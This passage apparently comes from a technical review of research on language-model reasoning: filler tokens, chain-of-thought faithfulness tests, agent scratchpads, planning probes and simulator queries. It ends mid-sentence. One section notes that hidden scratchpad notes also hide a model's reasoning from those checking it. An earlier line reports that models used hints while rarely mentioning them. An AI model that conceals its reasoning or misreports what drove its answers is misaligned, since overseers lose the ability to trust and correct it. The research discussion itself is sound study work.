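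One way to separate these explanations is to replace the written steps with meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots. The dots give the model more positions at which to compute, but no readable notes or worked solution. They also don't add sequential depth, because each dot is the same whatever the model has just computed, so it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens still solves only problems in TC⁰.

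Filler such as dots can still help with problems that split into many independent parts. Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer with 34 million parameters to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits in each place add up to a multiple of ten. For example, 27, 41 and 42 qualify because their first digits add up to 10, as do their second digits. The model solved this task perfectly with dots but not without them, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions with steps that didn't depend on one another. The more usual kind of solution, in which later steps build on earlier ones, wasn't enough.

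Pfau and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) later found gains in two open-weight models that, as far as anyone knows, had no special training with filler. The prompts included five worked examples with filler. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions that asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, DeepSeek V3 gained only three points and Kimi K2 about eight. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

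Brauer and colleagues also looked for intermediate values in the hidden states by translating each state into the tokens it most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the equations, each value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. With dots instead of steps, the values were spread across the dots and appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately. The dots seem to give the model more room for its ordinary single-pass computation rather than replace a written derivation. To test whether the model used these hidden states, the researchers copied them from the dots in one problem to the dots in another. In a task that involved adding a number to a numerical fact, the model then gave the answer to the problem the states came from 13% of the time.

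Extra computation alone does not appear to explain the whole benefit of a scratchpad. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on three artificial tasks and found that filler, which adds computation without written steps, beat answering at once but did not match written reasoning. The kind of filler also mattered. With ten worked multiplications in the prompt, the model reached about 91% accuracy without filler. Fibonacci numbers as filler added 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours brought accuracy close to zero.

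Filler is not a neutral control for the extra tokens in a scratchpad. It may allow hidden computation in the "off" condition, which makes the scratchpad's gain look too small, or disrupt the model, which makes the gain look too large. An experimenter should first compare several kinds of filler with an immediate answer. Even if both problems are ruled out, the experiment can't show whether the gain comes from sequential computation or memory, because meaningful steps restore both.

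### Which tasks gain

If written steps mainly add sequential work, they should help most on problems that need many dependent operations. A 2024 meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, *To CoT or not to CoT?*, supports this, finding that written reasoning helps mostly in mathematics and symbolic problems. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures for Qwen3-32B, whose native reasoning users can turn off. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent on ten of the paper's twelve tasks.

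| Task | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsum: last digit of the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list | 8.4 | 94.7 | 86.3 |
| Cycle: does a path connect two points? | 45.4 | 96.6 | 51.2 |
| Parity: does a digit occur an even number of times? | 46.8 | 80.9 | 34.1 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 49.0 | 97.9 | 48.9 |
| Zebra: logic puzzles | 50.6 | 90.2 | 39.6 |
| MuSR: reasoning about stories | 55.8 | 65.5 | 9.7 |
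| GPQA: expert science questions | 42.6 | 63.8 | 21.2 |
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 78.8 | 91.4 | 12.6 |
| QuALITY: questions about long texts | 92.6 | 97.3 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA: everyday knowledge | 77.6 | 82.3 | 4.7 |

Across the twelve tasks, gains averaged 57 points on the three artificial step-by-step tasks, 40 points on mathematics and logic, and 11 points on knowledge and reading. The older pattern broadly holds, but the 21-point gain on expert science questions is not negligible, and some of those questions need calculation. The mathematics scores come from multiple-choice versions of the problems, so they aren't comparable with the usual scores on those tests.

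With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B scored no better than guessing on Parity and Cycle. Xu and colleagues read this as support for the theoretical limits on a single pass. Parity is a poor example because it lies inside TC⁰, and Li and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer could learn it. The model's failure on Parity more likely reflects its training, or the way it was asked to answer, than a limit on what transformers can compute. A large gain from a scratchpad therefore does not prove that the task was impossible without one.

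### Cutting and altering the steps

A higher score with reasoning on doesn't show that the model used the steps it wrote. The model might settle on an answer early and then write a justification. Written reasoning can also omit something that influenced the answer. Brauer and colleagues cite tests in which reasoning models relied on hints in the prompt but, in many settings, mentioned them less than 20% of the time.

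Researchers can test the steps directly by damaging them. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) took problems with correct worked solutions and changed one step, for instance from 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32. They deleted all the later steps and measured the model's margin, meaning how strongly it preferred the correct answer to the best wrong one. Their score is the percentage of the margin lost:

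loss = 100 × (margin with intact steps − margin with damaged steps) ÷ |margin with intact steps|

A loss of 100 means the model no longer prefers the correct answer. A negative loss means the model preferred the correct answer more strongly after the damage.

On GSM8K, the average loss was about 97 for Llama 3.1 8B, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 61 for Gemma 2 9B, so all three models depended heavily on the written arithmetic. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about invented categories, the average loss was about 21 for Llama, 84 for DeepSeek-Coder and −52 for Gemma. Gemma still got 99% of those problems right, so it evidently didn't need the full written argument, which may even have hindered it.

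Ye and colleagues also looked for the point at which steps stop influencing the answer. They defined this "reasoning horizon" as the step, excluding the first, where damage caused the largest average loss, and reported that it falls 70–85% of the way through the solution. Only three of the nine combinations of model and task in their table fall within that range. The horizon is step 5 or 6 of 8 for GSM8K and step 9 or 11 of 12 for a bracket-matching task. On PrOntoQA, it is the last of the 16 steps for both Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, so those results show no decline.

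The method also makes late steps hard to judge. When the researchers damaged step 7, the model still had six correct steps to work from, compared with only one when they damaged step 2. A small loss at a late step may therefore mean that the model ignored the step, or that the earlier steps already contained everything it needed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest replacing a step while keeping the rest of the solution. They tested only three fairly small models, with 100 problems per task, so their results don't justify cutting the last fifth of a large model's reasoning.

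### How far ahead models plan

If a model computed its answer before writing, its early hidden states should contain that answer. Xu and colleagues trained small add-on networks, called probes, to predict the final answer from the hidden state at each point in the reasoning. They did this for Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the twelve tasks.

On Parity, the probes gave the correct answer a probability of about 50%, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit. The probability then jumped above 90%. On Cycle, it rose only after the model had traced a complete path or loop. Probes for other information also showed little long-range planning. They could often predict the next two tokens, but did worse further ahead. They predicted the total length of the reasoning well mainly when the model could estimate it from the length of the input.

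A probe can miss information that the hidden states hold in some other form, so these results don't rule out an early plan. They are consistent with the large gains from reasoning on the same tasks. Qwen3-32B guessed at Parity with reasoning off, and with reasoning on, the probe could read its answer only when the written count was complete.

On everyday knowledge and exam questions, the probes picked up a rough signal of the answer within the first few tokens. This signal was less accurate than the answers the model gave with reasoning off, so it seemed to be an early guess rather than a finished solution. When the signal's confidence was high, Xu and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning and had it answer immediately. They did this on 16% of the CommonsenseQA questions, 12% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy over the twelve tasks fell by only 0.03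 points.

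## What a private scratchpad adds to multi-step tasks

Most language-model agents can already write some reasoning before they act, so a scratchpad tool usually gives them a second place to write. Depending on its design, the tool may also keep notes that the agent would otherwise lose, or hide them from someone else. When researchers removed scratchpads from agents that solve puzzles, repair software and play games, the drop in performance ranged from nothing measurable to several percentage points. The size of the drop depends partly on what the agent can still write and keep without the tool.

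### The think tool on grid puzzles

The ablation by Moghe and Chin gives the clearest evidence of a benefit. When its native reasoning was off, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 57.50% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with the think tool and 51.75% without it.

Five "explorer" agents in the scaffold first study the example grids and write up the patterns they find. Five "definer" agents then read those summaries, and each writes a Python program that should turn any input grid into the right output. The definers lost their think tool while the explorers kept theirs, so the 5.75-point drop measures the tool's value only at the program-writing stage.

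Without the think tool, a definer could reason in writing only on the form for submitting its program. With the tool, it could also write any number of times before committing to a rule, and this extra place to reason added 5.75 points. By comparison, in a simpler system where the same model had to answer in a single call, adding one reasoning field before the answer raised its score by 14.5 points, from 15.5% to 30.0%.

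The think tool was fairly good value. It cost about 8 cents per puzzle, or roughly $1.40 for each additional puzzle solved. A more complex version of the scaffold, in which definers could send out new explorers, solved another 9.75% of the puzzles at roughly $3.80 for each additional one. There was no control with an equal token budget, so the agents might have spent the 8 cents just as well on something else.

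The result also comes from one model and one run per condition. Moghe and Chin estimate from informal comparisons that the noise in a single run is about ±2 points. A loss of 5.75 points is unlikely to be noise alone, but its exact size is uncertain. They repeated their main comparison of scaffolds on a second model, Qwen3-235B, but did not test removing the think tool on it.

Anthropic intended the think tool for agents that analyse tool results, follow long chains of tool calls, or make a series of decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. Coding agents fit this description better than puzzle solvers. An agent repairing a program may run dozens of commands, and if it misreads the code early on, all its later work may be wrong.

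### A scratchpad tool for coding agents

A similar tool made little difference in coding agents. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave agents a code repository and a bug description, then ran hidden tests on the agents' fixes. They tested three models with six sets of tools on 65 issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Live, running each combination ten times, for a total of 11,700 runs.

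In the baseline, the agent had only a command line. The scratchpad condition added a tool that accepts free text and returns a confirmation. The other four conditions offered simple editing commands, a search tool that takes questions in plain English, a tool for recording hypotheses, or Python in place of the command line. Each model fixed the issue in a similar share of runs under all six conditions.

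Xu and colleagues also measured consistency, meaning the chance that *k* runs on the same issue all succeed. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the successful ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all of them:

consistency = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

An issue that the agent fixes in 8 of 10 runs scores 56/252, or 22%, for *k* = 5. The table gives the average over the 65 issues, in percent.

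| Model | *k* = 5, command line only | *k* = 5, with scratchpad | *k* = 9, command line only | *k* = 9, with scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.0 | 26.8 | 26.6 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 25.2 | 24.9 |

All three models were slightly less consistent with the scratchpad. The drops are small and come without confidence intervals, so they are weak evidence of harm, but they make a large benefit unlikely. The simple editing commands did have a visible effect on the same measure, raising Qwen3-Coder's score for *k* = 5 from 4.6% to 10.6%. With ten runs per issue on these 65 issues, run-to-run noise in a comparison of plain success rates is about ±5 points at worst, so a gain as large as the one on the grid puzzles would probably have been visible.

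In most runs, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the scratchpad fewer than ten times over dozens of steps. Xu and colleagues compared the entries with the reasoning that the same models wrote in the baseline, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. Many entries scored above 0.6, so the models were often writing what they would have written anyway. The hypothesis tool had as little effect. It was meant to help agents weigh competing explanations of a bug, but in most runs the agent recorded one hypothesis or none.

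### Does a second place to write help?

Xu and colleagues explain their result by saying that the scratchpad supplies no new information, doesn't manage the agent's memory and doesn't make the model reason differently. An agent with only the command line could already write reasoning at every step, and that text stayed in the history it read later, so it could still reason in writing and keep notes without the scratchpad.

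The puzzle results fit this explanation, because the think tool gave the definers much more room to write. The cost per puzzle was almost 50% higher with the tool, which suggests that the definers also did more work. Making a model reason for longer may help in cases where only moving its reasoning elsewhere does not.

The two studies still differ in task, model and scaffold, and any of these might explain the difference in results. A proper test would be a two-by-two experiment that turns the scratchpad and the model's other reasoning on and off independently. If their benefits overlap, the scratchpad should help more when the other reasoning is off.

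### A plan before acting

A scaffold can also require the model to write something specific. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) had a model write a repair plan of at most eight steps, without changing any code, and then told it to follow the plan. They tested two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, which other developers had trained for coding, on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved.

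| Model | Scaffold | No plan | Own plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | Claude Code | 46.0 | 48.4 | 2.4 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | OpenCode | 35.8 | 38.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | Claude Code | 50.8 | 52.8 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | OpenCode | 26.2 | 28.0 | 1.8 |

All four differences are positive, but none is convincing alone. With one attempt at each of 500 issues, the 95% interval on each difference is about ±4 points if the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 across issues, and wider if the correlation is weaker. The four comparisons also use the same issues, so they aren't independent. The planning agent also had one extra turn, because its planning turn didn't count toward the turns allowed for the repair.

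In another condition, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Qwen3-Coder-480B) wrote the plan. Thangarajah and colleagues report that changing the source of the plan raised scores by more than moving models to an unfamiliar scaffold had lowered them. The model carrying out the repair and its scaffold stayed the same, so the gains came from the quality of the plan. A scratchpad can't help much if the model has no good plan to write in it. The score with an outside plan also depends on the planner's knowledge of programming, so it no longer measures what the weaker model can do with its own notes.

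### Search notes and two planning abilities

A scratchpad seems well suited to some planning problems, because the solver has to remember which possibilities it has already tried. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested this with eight types of questions about formal planning problems, 1,040 questions in all. Some types concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others concern the whole problem, such as whether a situation can ever be reached, or which facts (called landmarks) must become true at some point on every route to the goal.

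The models answered under three conditions: directly, after step-by-step reasoning in their thinking mode, or inside the coding agent OpenCode with four files for search notes. The files listed the situations still to explore, those already visited, the dead ends and the candidate answers. Eight models could operate the OpenCode set-up, and seven of them were no more accurate overall with it than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

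To see which kinds of question improved, Huang and colleagues fitted a statistical model from educational testing. It gives each combination of language model and condition two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, *b*₁ and *b*₂. The chance of a correct answer is

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Because the two parts are multiplied, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If the first part is 0.9 and the second 0.1, the chance of success is 9%, and a perfect first part would raise it only to 10%.

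The first ability mostly affects questions about single steps, and the second affects questions about reachability and landmarks. Larger models and longer reasoning raised the first ability but barely changed the second. The search files didn't raise the second either, although they record exactly what a solver must track to answer reachability and landmark questions. For Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy stayed close to zero on the questions with the highest difficulty for the second ability.

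One interpretation is that the files can store a search but the model still has to carry it out, by generating every possibility and checking each one correctly. The experiment doesn't establish this, because moving to OpenCode changed the whole harness as well as adding the files, and managing four files may have offset some of their benefit. A statistical model with two abilities predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for one with a single ability. Standard measures that penalise extra parameters also favoured two abilities, but the data come from only eleven AI models in three families.

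Another result from the same study suggests a problem that extra writing space might not fix. Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, while the models' written judgements were right 50% of the time. The hidden states apparently contained some useful information that was missing from the written judgements. But the probes had the advantage of training on labelled answers, so the gap may overstate what the models could have written.

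### Notes that last from one turn to the next

The coding agents kept their earlier reasoning in the context window, so they didn't need a scratchpad to preserve it. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) built a different kind of scaffold in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*. Three agents explore a game world called ALEM, where they gather materials, craft tools and fight. Some tasks need several agents to act on the same target in the same turn, and others need one agent to start something and another to finish it within a short time.

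The scaffold writes a new prompt for every turn. The prompt contains the rules, the current observation, messages from teammates, the agent's private scratchpad, and the last eight observations and actions. It doesn't include reasoning from earlier turns, so an agent can keep a plan only by writing it in the scratchpad or in a message.

On the hardest setting, Tessera and colleagues removed one aid at a time from teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro and teams of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. They report the percentage of the maximum reward that each team earned, as a coordination score for tasks needing several agents and a base score for all other tasks.

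| Condition | Gemini, coordination | Gemini, base | Gemma, coordination | Gemma, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aids | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No scratchpad | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Reasoning at its lowest (Gemini) or off (Gemma) | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Without the scratchpad, Gemini's coordination score fell by 4.4 points, or about a quarter, and its base score fell only slightly. Gemma's coordination score hardly changed, and its base score rose slightly. The Gemini teams played only ten games per condition, and the 95% interval on their coordination score with the scratchpad runs from 13.5 to 21.5. If the score without it is about as uncertain, the interval on the loss is roughly 4.4 ± 6 points, which includes zero. Gemma played twenty games per condition, and its intervals with and without the scratchpad overlap on both scores.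 The loss without messages is much larger and better established.

The two models' scratchpad entries may explain the difference. Gemini often used its scratchpad to plan ahead, sometimes turn by turn (use a tool at turn 9, move west at turn 10, give wood to a teammate at turn 11). Gemma usually wrote one line with its position and condition, much of which would appear in the next observation anyway. Tessera and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, label a sample of entries without knowing which model wrote them. It found an ordered plan in 68.7% of Gemini's entries and 32.5% of Gemma's, and a fallback plan in 17.9% and 3.5%.

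Two thirds of Gemma's reasoning traces contained a plan with several steps. But when Gemma planned in its reasoning, it also recorded a plan in its scratchpad or messages only 60% of the time, compared with 89% for Gemini. The rest of Gemma's plans disappeared when the next turn began. This could explain the scores but doesn't prove the cause, because the two models differ in many other ways. An experimenter could test the explanation by instructing Gemma to save its plan every turn, then removing the scratchpad again.

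In the study, turning off a model's other reasoning also changed what it wrote in the scratchpad. Gemma's entries grew from 153 to 228 characters on average, and the share containing words such as "will" or "next" doubled from 37% to 74%. Gemma seems to have moved some of its thinking into the scratchpad, as the overlap explanation predicts, but both its scores still fell. Gemini's entries instead shrank from 207 to 69 characters, and its turn-by-turn plans almost vanished. Gemini seems to use the scratchpad more to store the results of its reasoning than to replace that reasoning.

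These are three of the four conditions in a two-by-two design that varies reasoning and the scratchpad. The fourth, teams with both aids reduced, is missing. If the aids worked independently, its coordination score would be 13.1 + 9.7 − 17.5 = 5.3 for Gemini, and the same calculation also gives 5.3 for Gemma. A lower score would mean a negative interaction, and a higher score a positive one.

### Somewhere to keep a secret

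An ALEM agent's teammates cannot read its scratchpad, but Tessera and colleagues did not test a version they could read. Gemini's loss therefore reflects the value of keeping notes, not of hiding them. In a puzzle or a coding task there is often nobody to hide notes from, and a model computes the same thing from the same text in its context whether or not anyone else can see it.

A scratchpad has to be private when the task requires keeping a secret. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) studied games in which the model has to choose something, keep it hidden and answer questions about it consistently. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows where each correctly guessed letter belongs.

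Suppose the visible pattern is "_ a _ e" and the host may have chosen either "cake" or "game". The player now guesses *k*. If the word is "cake", the host must show "_ a k e", and if it is "game", the host must say that there is no *k*. A host that sees only the public conversation draws its reply from

*y*ₜ ~ π(· | *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

where *H*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, *x*ₜ the new guess and π the model's way of choosing a reply. The conversation is the same for both words, so the probabilities of each reply are the same too, and the host can't be sure of giving the right reply in both cases. It could remove the ambiguity by writing the word into the conversation, but then it would no longer be secret. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no agent limited to the public conversation can guarantee both secrecy and consistency.

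The argument holds only if the word varies from game to game. A host that always used "cake" could recall it every turn without notes, although anyone who had played before would know the answer. A host could also never choose a word and just keep its replies consistent with at least one. The player would see no contradiction, so no one can tell from the transcript of a single game whether the host ever had a word in mind.

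Baldelli and colleagues therefore copied the conversation after four turns and continued each copy separately. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was one of five candidates. All five fitted the clues so far, and one was the revealed word. The model passed only if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four and hadn't already given the word away. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that each of the larger models passed.

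| What the model could keep | GPT-OSS 120B, Hangman | Qwen3 235B, Hangman | GPT-OSS 120B, diagnosis | Qwen3 235B, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 12 | 12 | 26 | 14 |
| All its native reasoning | 82 | 98 | 54 | 82 |
| Private notes, when it chose to update them | 72 | 78 | 50 | 26 |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 98 | 100 | 96 | 56 |

The models usually failed when they had only the public conversation, because the scaffold discarded their private reasoning after each turn. Four existing memory systems, designed to retrieve facts from long conversations, passed at most 14% of Hangman games with any model. They store what the model and the user have said to each other, which doesn't include the secret.

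Keeping the native reasoning between turns solved most of the problem in Hangman. So an agent that retains its reasoning, as Anthropic's newer models do by default, may not need a separate scratchpad to store a secret. But the accumulated reasoning took up about ten times as much of the context window as the scratchpad notes, which were usually under 100 tokens.

The last two rows of the table differ in whether scratchpad access was optional or forced. Both models passed more often when the scaffold required an update every turn than when they chose when to update. Smaller models were worse at managing notes. Qwen3 32B passed 12% of Hangman games when updates that replaced the whole text were optional, and 92% when they were forced.

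A model can fail even when it has a private place to write. On the diagnosis task, Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of runs under any method, often because it named its condition in the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that its training to be open and helpful outweighed the rules of the game.

Hidden notes let a model keep a secret from a player, but they also hide its reasoning from anyone checking its behaviour. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that users and providers can't easily examine such a workspace without monitoring. Logging the notes avoids this problem and also lets an experimenter check whether the model chose a word before the first guess.

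## Tools that report what an action would do

A scratchpad can hold only what a model has read or worked out. On the icy grid, a model could not work out whether B3 was icy by writing, but it could find out with one outcome query. A query can also save a model work that it could have done itself, such as tracing a route across a map. In experiments, though, agents with access to a simulator have often done no better than agents without one, even when the simulator's predictions were perfect.

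### A query step by step

Qian and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop. At turn *t*, the environment is in state *S*ₜ, and the model has a record *T*ₜ of its actions and their results. The model chooses an action *a*ₜ and a place to apply it, either the real environment *E* or a simulator *W*, which researchers often call a world model. If it chooses the simulator, then

predicted state = *W*(*S*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

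*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *T*ₜ plus (simulator, *a*ₜ, predicted state)

The simulator predicts the result without changing the real state, and the software adds the prediction to the model's record. If the model acts in the real environment instead, the new state is *E*(*S*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and the software adds that result to the same record.

On the icy grid, the model queries "south" from B2. The simulator slides a copy of the agent over B3 and returns "pit", while the real agent stays on B2. The record then contains both real and simulated events, so each entry must be labeled as one or the other. A model that overlooked the label might plan its next move from the wrong square.

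In these tests, each query also used up a turn, just as a real action did, and an episode lasted at most 15 turns. One turn could cover up to three moves, so a model could try out a short route with a single query.

### Where the prediction comes from

An exact copy of the environment gives the most reliable predictions. For their agent tasks, Qian and colleagues cloned the current state, carried out the proposed moves in the clone and returned pictures of the result. This works only when the environment is software that the experimenter controls. The clone also contains facts hidden from the model, such as icy squares missing from the model's map. If the environment involves chance, the clone must also include the state of the random number generator, or it will return only one of several possible outcomes.

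A rule engine is a program that applies written rules. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares such programs with a language model that predicts each next state directly. The programs matched the true sequence of states in all 24 test runs, and the language model did so in none. In one toy world, the language model made its first error at about the second step on average. The programs had the advantage of complete rules, which are seldom available in real environments. For example, a rule engine for the icy grid would predict a safe stop on B3 if it had no rule about ice.

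Developers train learned simulators on records of actions and results, so these simulators don't need written rules. However, according to *Beyond State Consistency* (2026), existing text simulators mainly learn to match the wording of the real result, which doesn't guarantee that they preserve the consequences that matter for the next action. For example, "the agent slides south and stops on B3" is worded much like "the agent slides south into the pit", even though the results are very different.

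A general language model can also act as the simulator if the prompt asks it to predict the next state. *From Word to World* (2025) notes that the text an agent sees usually describes only part of the true state. A model that works from this text therefore cannot account for hidden ice. It may also misapply the rules. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) tested language models on all 100 combinations of position and move on a 5×5 grid. The models were noticeably less accurate when they had to infer the rules of movement.

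Small errors add up over a long plan. If a simulator predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts all 20 steps of a 20-step plan correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

A simulator's speed limits how far ahead an agent can look. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text simulators, says that shallow lookahead takes little compute but misses later consequences, while deep search takes exponentially more compute. With four possible moves from each square, looking five moves ahead means simulating 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 moves. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, the rule engine ran 14,997 steps a second and the language model ran 0.32. At those speeds, the search would take the rule engine about a tenth of a second and the language model more than an hour.

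### The model as its own simulator

When the same language model both plans and predicts the results of actions, a query works more like a structured scratchpad. The model has to write down what it expects each action to do before it chooses one, but the query adds no outside facts.

*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested this on 24 tasks that required calls to several online services. The baseline was a ReAct agent, which saw the real result of each call before making the next. The other agents planned all their calls in simulation before carrying them out. One type built a single plan step by step, and the other searched through many possible plans. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did the planning throughout. The simulator was either gpt-oss-120b itself, Claude Sonnet 4.6, or AWM-4B, a small model trained to imitate such services. Another language model graded the results,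 shown here in percent.

| Agent | Simulator | Task fulfilment | Suitable tools | Correct parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 46.8 | 41.5 | 31.3 |
| Single plan | Same model | 38.5 | 42.5 | 47.8 |
| Single plan | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.4 | 53.1 | 65.9 |
| Single plan | AWM-4B | 33.7 | 45.2 | 40.4 |
| Search | Same model | 32.8 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| Search | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.5 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
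| Search | AWM-4B | 31.6 | 33.6 | 48.4 |

Every agent with a simulator filled in the parameters of its calls more accurately than the baseline but fulfilled less of what the task asked for. These agents also used more tokens, up to 302,000 per task compared with 49,000 for the baseline. About 22% of the baseline's calls failed, while none of the other agents' calls did. Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that the main purpose of simulation is to avoid failed and unnecessary calls, and that task fulfilment doesn't measure this, though their argument may not persuade a user who needs the task done.

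The comparison doesn't isolate the simulator's effect, because only the baseline agent could change course after seeing a real result. The others carried out their plans without revising them, because Ganapavarapu and Patel left out revision on account of its cost. This difference alone might explain the lower fulfilment scores.

In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues built an agent that extracts short facts from each attempt at a task and uses them to simulate the results of later actions. On the icy grid, one fall might produce the fact "B3 is ice", and the model's next simulation of "south" would then be correct. Across three sets of text environments, including versions of the ice game FrozenLake, this agent earned more reward than ReAct and than agents that searched without such facts. Because the facts came from earlier attempts, the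 results don't show how well a model can simulate an environment it has never tried.

### When a query is worth its cost

In decision theory, the value of information is how much it improves the expected result of a decision. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this idea to questions an agent might ask a user, weighting each possible answer by how likely the agent thinks it is. The same method works for outcome queries.

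Suppose that reaching the goal on the icy grid earns 20 points, each turn costs 1 point, and falling into the pit earns nothing and ends the run. Suppose also that only B3 might be icy, with probability *p*. The southern route takes three moves and the northern route five, so the expected scores are:

go north = 20 − 5 = 15

go south = (1 − *p*) × 17 + *p* × (−1) = 17 − 18*p*

query "south", then choose = (1 − *p*) × 17 + *p* × 15 − 1 = 16 − 2*p*

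The query is the best choice when *p* is between 1/16 and 1/2 (about 6% and 50%). If ice is less likely than that, the agent should risk the southern route. If it is more likely, the agent should take the northern route without querying, because the query could save at most two moves. If the northern route took nine moves instead of five, the query would be the best choice for any *p* between about 8% and 83%.

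These figures assume that the simulator is always right. When *p* is 20%, querying it adds 1.6 points before deducting for the turn it uses, so the query is worthwhile. If the simulator is wrong one time in five, the gain falls to about 0.6 points, and the agent does better to go north without asking. A model that rarely queries a simulator may therefore be making a sensible choice.

### Nine models with an exact copy

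Qian and colleagues tested nine vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The tasks included FrozenLake, in which the model moves a figure across a frozen lake while avoiding holes. In Navigation, the model moves through indoor scenes in first person; in PrimitiveSkill, it handles objects with a robot arm; and in Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto target squares.

Each model attempted every task once in each of three modes, with the tool absent, optional or forced. The usage rates imply 684 tasks per mode: 64 in FrozenLake, 300 in Navigation, 256 in PrimitiveSkill and 64 in Sokoban. The table gives each model's average success across all tasks, in percent, and the share of episodes in the optional mode in which it made at least one query.

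| Model | No simulator | Optional | Forced | Usage when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 4 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 16 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 38 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 27 | 23 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42 | 38 | 27 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20 | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40 | 34 | 24 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37 | 33 | 24 | 22 |

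With optional access to the simulator, six of the nine models did worse, by 4 to 8 points. For GPT-5, about 64 failures became successes and 58 successes became failures. The net gain of 0.9 points has a 95% interval of about ±3, so it is not evidence of a benefit. For Llama 4 Maverick, which queried the simulator in almost every episode, 79 results improved and 134 got worse. Its loss of 8 points has an interval of about ±4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

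All nine models did worst when they had to query the simulator, but the turn limit accounts for some of this. In Navigation, GPT-4o-mini spent 13.9 of its 14.7 turns per episode on queries, which left less than one turn for real movement, and its success rate fell from 26% to 5%. Qian and colleagues report no meaningful difference in the number of turns between modes, but in their own figures GPT-4o-mini's average over all tasks rose from 9.3 turns without the simulator to 14.4 with forced use. On FrozenLake, where routes are short, GPT-5 solved 91% of games with forced use, compared with 77% without the simulator. An experimenter could separate the effect of the predictions from the loss of turns by repeating the forced mode without counting queries as turns.

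Qian and colleagues also gave the models four sets of questions about pictures, with a video generator called Wan2.1 as the simulator. Optional access to the generator changed each model's average accuracy by at most one point. Only the two Llama models queried it on more than a tenth of the questions.

### More changed results than queries

GPT-5's largest gain was on FrozenLake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89% although it used the simulator in only 20% of the games. If access changed nothing in the other games, the usage-rate formula gives

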